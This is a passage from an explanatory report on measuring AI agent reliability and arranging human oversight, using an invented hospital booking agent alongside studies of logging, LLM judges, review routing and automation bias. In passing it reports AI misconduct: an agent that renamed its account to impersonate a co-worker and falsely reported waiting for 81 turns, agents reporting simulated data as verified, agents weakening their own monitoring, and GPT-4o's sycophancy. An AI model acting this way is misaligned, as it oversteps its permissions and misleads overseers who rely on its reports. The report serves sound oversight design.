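| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
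| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real scores are much higher than they would be if mistakes were independent, because a model's mistakes cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles agent B. Its chance of getting a prompt right four times out of four was 97.5%, almost the same as its chance of getting it right on a single try. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

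These scores do not estimate error rates in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the follow-up agent, which reads text, would probably fail in other ways.

### How errors build up over a long run

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 100 steps all succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to half:

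steps = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

This gives 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks practical.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by asking models to keep a running total as words came up, using a list that gave a number for each word. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per step fell as the run went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, the models made more mistakes. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect.

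Correcting mistakes along the way raises the agent's success rate. If the agent notices and corrects half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a 100-step task succeeds 61% of the time. The hospital should therefore measure success on whole bookings, both short and long, instead of calculating it from the success rate of single steps.

### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and its effect became visible after a further 67% of the run. Most errors were wrong decisions or invented facts. These findings are a reason to have a person approve the agent's plan before it acts.

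In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have removed the error in 35 runs. In most of the other runs, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated the error. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent checker that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, although they did not rerun the agents to test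 this.

A language model did the analysis, and the study has no figures for how often people would agree with it. In 88 runs where human labels already identified the decisive mistake, the model's answer was within one step of the label 59% of the time. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice an error and recover.

### What to log

An ordinary software log might show that the follow-up agent ran and sent a letter. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), an agent's log must also cover its exchanges with the model, its use of tools and any messages between agents. For the follow-up agent, the hospital could keep these records:

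| Record | Contents | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The radiology report, the standing instructions and everything else sent to the model | A missing page or a changed instruction |
| Versions and settings | Model, agent software, tools and reasoning effort | A change by the supplier |
| Tool calls | Each search or booking, with its details and the reply | An appointment for the wrong patient |
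| Results | The booking, the letter, any error and the source of the final answer | A crash that looks like an answer |

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that records both the model name the user requested and the name the supplier returned, because the same name may not always refer to the same model. It also matters whether an agent produced the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, the supplier's content filter stopped the agents and the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had produced.

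Tool calls can reveal faults that are missing from the agent's own messages. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a co-worker, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Those reports look harmless, but the log shows an unauthorised change to a user account.

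Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the hospital must keep the logs where the agent cannot alter or disable them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for protecting the logs and making tampering evident. Combining logs from several suppliers is harder. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* offers a common format, but its status was still "Development" in April 2026.

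### Rerunning a fixed test set

The hospital could keep 200 past reports for which staff have agreed on the correct action, and run the agent five times on each in a copy of the booking system. It should repeat the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or settings change, and every week in case the supplier has changed something without notice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes lasting changes and side effects in its definition of success, so a run that books the right scan but cancels the patient's other appointment would fail.

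The test set should include the same request in different words. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

Detecting a small decline requires many runs. Suppose the success rate falls from 90% to 87%. The hospital would need about 1,770 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same reports for both versions reduces this number, because differences in difficulty cancel out. But if failures cluster on certain reports, five runs on one report provide less information than one run on each of five reports.

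### Grading live work with another model

A fixed test set cannot include unusual reports that arrive later, so the hospital also needs to grade a random sample of live work. If staff cannot grade enough, a second language model can act as a judge. The hospital should give the judge the radiology report and the tool calls as well as the letter, because without them the judge will miss the kind of evidence that the agents ignored in the failed runs.

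The judge makes mistakes too, so the hospital has to correct the share of outputs it flags, much as it worked out how common bleeding was from the share of scans flagged. Suppose the judge flags 8% of outputs, catches 80% of real faults and clears 96% of good outputs. If *f* is the true fault rate, the flags consist of the faults it catches and the good outputs it wrongly flags:

0.08 = 0.80 × *f* + 0.04 × (1 − *f*)

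Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 5.3%

or, in general,

true fault rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Of 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 80, about 42 correctly and 38 wrongly, and misses about 11 faults. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula that statisticians have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in diagnostic tests.

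*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge model's error rates on a calibration set, which consists of outputs graded by both people and the judge. The human graders should not see the judge's verdicts. If they find 100 faulty outputs and 200 good ones, and the judge flags 80 of the faulty ones and clears 192 of the good ones, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 96%.

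The uncertainty in these figures carries over to the corrected rate. If the judge has graded 5,000 live outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.3% runs from about 1.7% to 8.8%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 200 good outputs in the calibration set. With 1,000, the margin of error would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 1.9. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten outputs of each kind, and using it to decide how many more of each to label.

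Finding 100 faulty outputs takes more work, since a random sample would need about 1,900 outputs. Searching only flagged outputs would be quicker, but it would hide the faults the judge missed, just as leaving unflagged scans unread would hide what the detector missed. *Humanity's First Exam* has a similar gap in its grading, which used a language model as the judge. A second model rechecked the answers marked wrong and questioned only 3% of those verdicts, but this could not reveal wrong answers that the judge had marked right.

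### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, the value expected from a judge that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this sum minus 1, known as *J*, with a confidence interval. In the example, *J* is 0.76.

Changing the model can also make the calibration out of date. Suppose the supplier's update makes the follow-up agent's faults more frequent but subtler, so that the true rate rises from 5.3% to 7% while the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The judge would then flag 0.60 × 7% + 0.04 × 93%, or 7.9% of outputs. The hospital would see slightly fewer flags than before and, using the old calibration, conclude that the agent had improved.

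Lee and colleagues show that a calibration can carry over to new outputs if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct. Fiedler found that this condition failed in practice. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Sharing a calibration between models could even lead to an apparently confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The hospital should therefore have staff grade a fresh sample after every important version change. Fiedler's simulations gave more stable results when the judge's verdicts were combined with a labelled sample, as in the earlier method for correcting the detector's predictions, but this approach also needs labels for each model.

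### Declines that people noticed and tests missed

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard tests had generally looked good and that a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began withdrawing the update.

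Part of the problem was that the trial with users relied on much the same signal as the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and OpenAI thinks these ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. The trial also took ratings and preferences into account, so a flattering model could do well in both. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measured results are good.

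Anthropic's failure later that year came instead from three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which the company describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault, introduced on 5 August 2025, initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August.

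Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The average success rate would also have changed little at first, falling by only 0.8 percentage points even if every misdirected request had failed. The harm was concentrated among some users, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next one. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. The company responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the live systems.

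A similar case followed in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Date | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
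| 26 March | A fault repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after an idle hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction limited the length of messages | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its tests. Weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the length limit, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Its earlier tests had also suggested that medium effort would reduce quality only slightly. Such a setting can have a much larger effect elsewhere. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

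A hospital that logged only the model's name would have missed all three changes. Staff reports could have provided an earlier clue, especially if each included the run number, so that engineers could look up the exact software version and settings. Counting reports per 1,000 runs for each version would help to distinguish a real decline from routine complaints, although the rate might also rise because staff had heard about a problem and started looking for it.

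## Choosing which cases a person reviews

A busy AI system produces far more outputs than anyone can read, so an organisation has to decide when people step in and which cases they review.

### When a person steps in

People can approve actions beforehand, watch the system at work, review what it has done, or control it as a whole through its permissions, thresholds and totals. The choice depends mainly on how fast the system works, whether anyone can undo its mistakes and how many cases there are.

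| Arrangement | Speed | Mistakes | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The work can wait minutes or hours | Costly or irreversible | Low |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Slow enough for a person to react | Harm builds up gradually | A few runs at a time |
| Review afterwards | Any | Reversible if found soon | Medium, or high with sampling |
| Control of the system as a whole | Too fast for individual checks | Minor one by one, serious in bulk | Very high |

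The invented hospital's follow-up agent, which books scans and writes to patients, needs more than one of these. Cancelling an appointment should need approval, because another patient may take the slot within minutes. Review of a scan booking for next month can wait until the following day. Letters are harder because nobody can recall them once they are sent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that a person who arrives after the consequential change has no meaningful control. The hospital could hold all letters until the evening to give staff a few hours to correct them.

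Supervision is hard to do well. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at watching passively for long periods. An agent that finishes a booking in 40 seconds also leaves little time to react. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they did little real-time monitoring. They mostly reviewed finished work, but they also planned tasks with the agent and restricted what it could do before it started.

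Restrictions of this kind are common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 agent systems in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed systems, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they evaluated outputs, and 74% of them relied mainly on human checking. Some teams let agents read data but not change anything. For example, one agent wrote bug reports for engineers without changing the live system.

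The survey drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks and closed in October 2025. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so the step limits may well have loosened since then.

### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for documenting such arrangements. It separates the task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. A radiologist reading a flagged scan is working in the task layer and moves into the oversight layer when she overrides the flag.

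The oversight layer usually needs dividing further:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it, for instance by retraining a model that has drifted.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to require retraining.

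The framework comes with a template. For the task layer, an organisation records the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people involved and their authority, and the rules they work under. For each kind of oversight, it then records the purpose, the tools, the staff and how they coordinate with other teams. The last part, on process, covers which signals the overseers receive and how often, how they assess risk, how they decide, and what they can do about a problem.

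Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The template was useful there, but the four trials tested whether it prompted good questions, not whether oversight caught more errors afterwards. The framework is also less useful where many agents interact, because real-time oversight may then be infeasible.

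### Referral by confidence

A template can record who reviews cases, but the organisation still needs a rule for picking them. The commonest rule is referral by confidence: accept an output if the system's stated confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise send it to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted outputs) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

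In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this to 16 AI agents that each answered 750 questions about patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half the cases to find the threshold that met a reliability target with the least review, then tested it on the other half. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received.

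Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own but needed very different amounts of review to meet a target of 76%. The accuracy of accepted answers below follows from the other figures:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
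| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Both agents ended well above 76% because the researchers added a margin of five percentage points and required the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, to clear the target.

The exact gap between the agents should be read with caution because it depends partly on which confidence thresholds are available. In another pair with identical accuracy, the agent with the more informative confidence needed a person to review 61.9% of cases, against 33.9% for the other, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. An agent that states only a few confidence values leaves few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated just five values and could meet the target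 only by sending every case to a person.

If a system refers only cases below a confidence threshold to a person, nobody reviews the errors it makes with high confidence. A calibration test, which compares the system's confidence with its accuracy on past cases, helps only while new cases resemble the old ones.

Referring cases to a person also fails when reviewers struggle with the same cases as the system. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that referred cases may be harder than average, so reviewers' success rate on ordinary work could overstate how many referred cases they would resolve. If reviewers resolved only 75% of referred cases, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not.

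### Learning to defer

Learning to defer tries to deal with weak reviewers by comparing the system's likely performance on each case with the reviewer's. A case should go to a person when

(system's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If an error costs ten times as much as a review and reviewers never make mistakes, a case is worth referring only when the system's chance of error is above 10%. This is the earlier rule of accepting only outputs with more than 90% confidence. If reviewers are wrong 8% of the time, the threshold rises to 18%.

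The more interesting consequence is that the least certain case may not be the best one to refer. Take two scans:

| | System's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with motion blur | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Scan from an unfamiliar scanner | 30% | 5% | 25 |

Referral by confidence would send the blurred scan to a reviewer first, although the reviewer could do little with it. Learning to defer would send the other scan instead. The blurred scan probably needs to be retaken, but neither method includes that option in its basic form.

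Learning to defer requires an estimate of how likely the reviewers are to be wrong, so the hospital needs the correct answers and the reviewers' unaided answers for many of the same cases. It may have few such records, and they go out of date when staff change or the workload rises. Confident errors also remain a problem, because a router that underestimates the system's chance of error won't send the case to a person. For a small department with changing staff, a confidence threshold plus a few fixed rules, such as "always review scans from the new machine", is probably more dependable.

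### Working out a review budget

In practice, the number of reviewers often determines the threshold. Suppose the invented hospital no longer reads every scan because its radiologists can read only 1,500 a month. Reading all 925 flagged scans leaves them time for 575 of the 9,075 unflagged ones, which include 50 bleeds that the detector missed.

If the radiologists review the 575 scans about which the detector was least certain, and these contain 30 of the 50 missed bleeds, they will find 24 at a catch rate of 80%. The other 26 bleeds remain missed, six because a radiologist overlooked them and 20 because they were in scans that nobody read.

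| Unflagged scans read | Missed bleeds among them | Caught | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 575 at random | 3.2 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 575 least certain | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| All 9,075 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Choosing scans by uncertainty takes about 24 readings for each bleed caught, compared with 227 when choosing at random. The remaining 8,500 scans contain only 20 bleeds, so catching one more among them would take about 530 readings.

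The calculation assumes that radiologists confirm every correct alert. If they wrongly dismissed 5% of the 450 real bleeds among the alerts, they would miss 22 or 23, nearly as many as they found in the unflagged scans. It may therefore be worth having a second radiologist check every dismissed alert before spending more time on the unflagged scans.

Like targeted sampling, reading only the uncertain cases would miss confident errors. If a new scanner caused the detector to miss 50 more bleeds a month, all with high confidence, the number going unnoticed would rise from about 26 to about 76. The radiologists would still find about 24 among the uncertain scans, and alerts would fall by only 5%, which could be mistaken for chance variation.

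Moving 100 of the 575 readings to a random sample of the confident negatives gives a little protection. Over six months, the radiologists would expect to find about four bleeds in that sample instead of one. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a similar method. An AI judge scores each output, experts review the low-confidence ones, and the team also checks a random share of the rest.

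### Telling reviewers where to look

In the examples so far, the reviewer had to search a whole case for errors. An AI system could instead point to a specific suspected error, which should take less time to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates both approaches for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefits themselves, so states have a strong reason to check applications before paying.

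The simulation used official audits from 2024, which record the errors that auditors found in a sample of cases. It compared three ways of directing reviewers:

- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest for mistakes.
- A language model flags particular discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip, and reviewers check the flags.
- Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

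Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above 6%, risk scores alone brought 25 below that threshold, flags alone brought 19 and the combination brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combination in the median case. Flags alone worked quickly in California but never got Massachusetts below 6%, because a language model cannot find income that the applicant never reported.

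However, Chohlas-Wood created the flags without a real AI system, by assuming that the AI would find 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. Checking a flag took five minutes and, when the flag was right, corrected the error 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, took ten minutes and succeeded 50% of the time. On these figures, an hour of checking flags corrects 7.7 errors, while an hour of searching fixes at most three parts of a case, even if every part searched contains an error.

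Much of the cost advantage therefore follows from the assumptions. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places when the simulation varied them one at a time, including with slower reviews and weaker detection. This is a good argument for a pilot, but not yet evidence that a state would save money. A pilot should also check for errors that reviewers miss in flagged cases, because under the combined method they check only the flags in those cases.

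### Approval requests in agent products

Programming agents can require people to approve large numbers of actions. In its original default mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It asks for approval before going beyond those limits, such as by using the network. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve a single action or allow that type of action for the whole session.

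Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, while the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. A plan gives the user something to judge, and the user sees it before the agent has done much work.

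Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

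Rules based on risk can cut the number of requests without giving up control of the dangerous ones. For the follow-up agent, they might be:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the report or search for free appointments | Allow |
| Book a free appointment | Allow, and review the next day |
| Write a standard letter | Hold until the evening so that staff can check it |
| Cancel an appointment or write a non-standard letter | Ask a person first |
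| Send records outside the hospital | Always block |

If an agent handles 400 reports a month in 12 steps each, approving every step means 4,800 requests, or about 27 hours of work at 20 seconds each. If the rules require approval only for cancellations and unusual letters, and one report in 20 needs one of these, staff get 20 requests a month. They could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. The rules must depend on what an action does, though, since a rule that allows any command of a certain type can let a harmful one through.

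### Should another AI system review first?

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a second AI system that answers most approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a separate agent in Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox, while the main agent keeps the same limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven refusals, the main agent switched to a safer method in four cases, and the other three went to the user. Anthropic's version has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026.

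One argument for having people review only some cases is that they review poorly when there are too many. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and swapped one routine request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an AI check blocked 89% of the same commands. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval request as another obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

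Research on failed agent runs gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues judged that human review could have caught the error in 33% of the runs, far fewer than an independent AI checker could have, but they tested neither method.

There are also serious objections. Both companies were testing their own products, and Anthropic's testers may have been less careful than usual because they had no real project to protect. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which their AI reviewer approved actions it should have refused, and they warn that it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions or does harm inside the sandbox. A reviewer built on a similar model, or given the same information, may also repeat the first system's mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a reviewer adds little when it has the same information as the system it checks.

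Adding a person behind the AI check may help less than hoped. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of them. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve every request would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

That result applies to people answering a long series of requests. Someone who receives three a day could study each one properly, but might still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked agents' work actively and confidently but still missed hidden defects.

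AI-first review is a reasonable choice for frequent, routine requests that people would otherwise approve without reading. It is a weaker choice for rare actions with severe consequences, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The invented hospital could let an AI reviewer screen the agent's ordinary bookings and letters, as long as the reviewer sees the original radiology report and not just the agent's summary. Staff would still have to approve each cancellation and check a random sample of what the AI reviewer passed.

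## Enabling reviewers to catch errors

Sending the right cases to a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer cannot recognise an error or do anything about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system:

| Condition | In the invented hospital | How it can fail |
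|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The radiologist can override a flag, and the override takes effect | The queue software ignores her change |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a wrong output and correct it | She cannot open the patient's earlier scans |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task and act on her decision | She is exhausted after a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how many scans she reads |

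A reviewer with two duties can have conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair selection. Article 14 of the AI Act mostly concerns reviewers' power and knowledge, so the deployer has to support their attention and motivation.

### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer can catch more errors simply by objecting more often, but will then also overturn more correct outputs. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, therefore separates the ability to tell errors from correct outputs from the readiness to object. It assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for errors, and that the reviewer objects when her suspicion passes a limit. The usual measure of ability is

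*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs overturned)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0. A radiologist who catches 70% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs has a *d*′ of 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. Someone who objects at random scores zero, however often she objects.

The invented detector makes 525 errors in 10,000 scans: 50 missed bleeds and 475 false alerts. Here are three radiologists with the same ability who differ only in their readiness to object:

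| Readiness | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 81% | 10% | 1,046 |
| Medium | 70% | 5% | 631 |
| Low | 44% | 1% | 390 |

The radiologist who catches the smallest share of the detector's errors leaves the fewest errors overall.

### When review does harm

With medium readiness, review makes the results worse. The radiologist corrects 70% of the 525 errors, leaving about 158, but also overturns 5% of the 9,475 correct outputs, adding about 474 new errors. The total is about 631 errors, compared with 525 without review.

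Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds. If *c* is the share of errors caught and *e* is the system's error rate, this happens at an overturn rate of

*c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) = 0.70 × 525 / 9,475 = 3.9%

If the detector were wrong on only 1% of scans, the break-even rate would be 0.7%. As a system improves, a reviewer has to be more careful about objecting, or the review will do more harm than good.

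This calculation counts every error the same. If a missed bleed is as bad as nine false alerts, as the hospital's clinicians decided earlier, the result changes:

| | Missed bleeds | False alerts | Total cost, in false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 475 | 925 |
| Review | 37.5 | 594 | 931 |

Review now almost breaks even, and the break-even overturn rate rises to about 5%. If a miss were as bad as 99 false alerts, that rate would be 7.1%. If a second radiologist checked every dismissed alert, as suggested earlier, and caught all the real bleeds among them, the total cost would fall to about 729.

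Specialists can do far better than the hypothetical radiologist. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists wrongly reported bleeding on only 0.17% of scans without it. A hospital still needs to know its own reviewers' error rates, because less experienced staff or a harder task could raise those rates past the break-even point.

### Average results of combining people and AI

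Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

People and an AI system together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI system was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI system was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. For classifying birds, the AI system was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

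The pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage.

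These averages are a reason to doubt that adding a person always improves accuracy. They are less informative about oversight, which may be worthwhile if it prevents a few severe errors, even if it causes some minor ones.

Medical trials suggest that the form of the output also affects how well reviewers catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's untested explanation for the difference between the trials is that a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning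 as making one.

### Automation bias

The strongest experimental evidence of automation bias that Sánchez found comes from an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible, but real products make far fewer errors, so it doesn't show how often the bias does harm in practice.

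Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans where the AI system raised a false alarm as "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings.

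A missing flag can also mislead reviewers. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms in which an AI system had failed to mark some of the cancers. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the system. At the same rates, the radiologists would find about 36 of the 50 bleeds that the invented detector misses if they worked unaided, and about 20 if they used it.

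Automation bias may not be specific to machines. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

### Two studies of hiring

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers would stop an AI system from discriminating. It recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of the participants, 460 decided alone and 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 saw recommendations from a system that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent,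 Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed the fair and the discriminatory system equally often. When deciding on their own, they had slightly favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, and the discriminatory one turned it into a bias against women. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

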